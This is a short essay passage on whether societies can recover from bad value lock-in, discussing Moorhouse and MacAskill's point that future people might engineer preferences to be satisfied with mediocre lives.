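Recovery also depends on somebody wanting it. People in Argyris's newspaper or under a dictator could at least feel that something was wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future people might design their own and their children's preferences so that they were thoroughly satisfied with very mediocre lives. Such people would have the time and perhaps the power to change course, but no wish to. Their chance of escape would depend on some flaw in the design, such as a child who grew up discontented, and an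 institution that checked its citizens as carefully as it checked its copies would look for such children.
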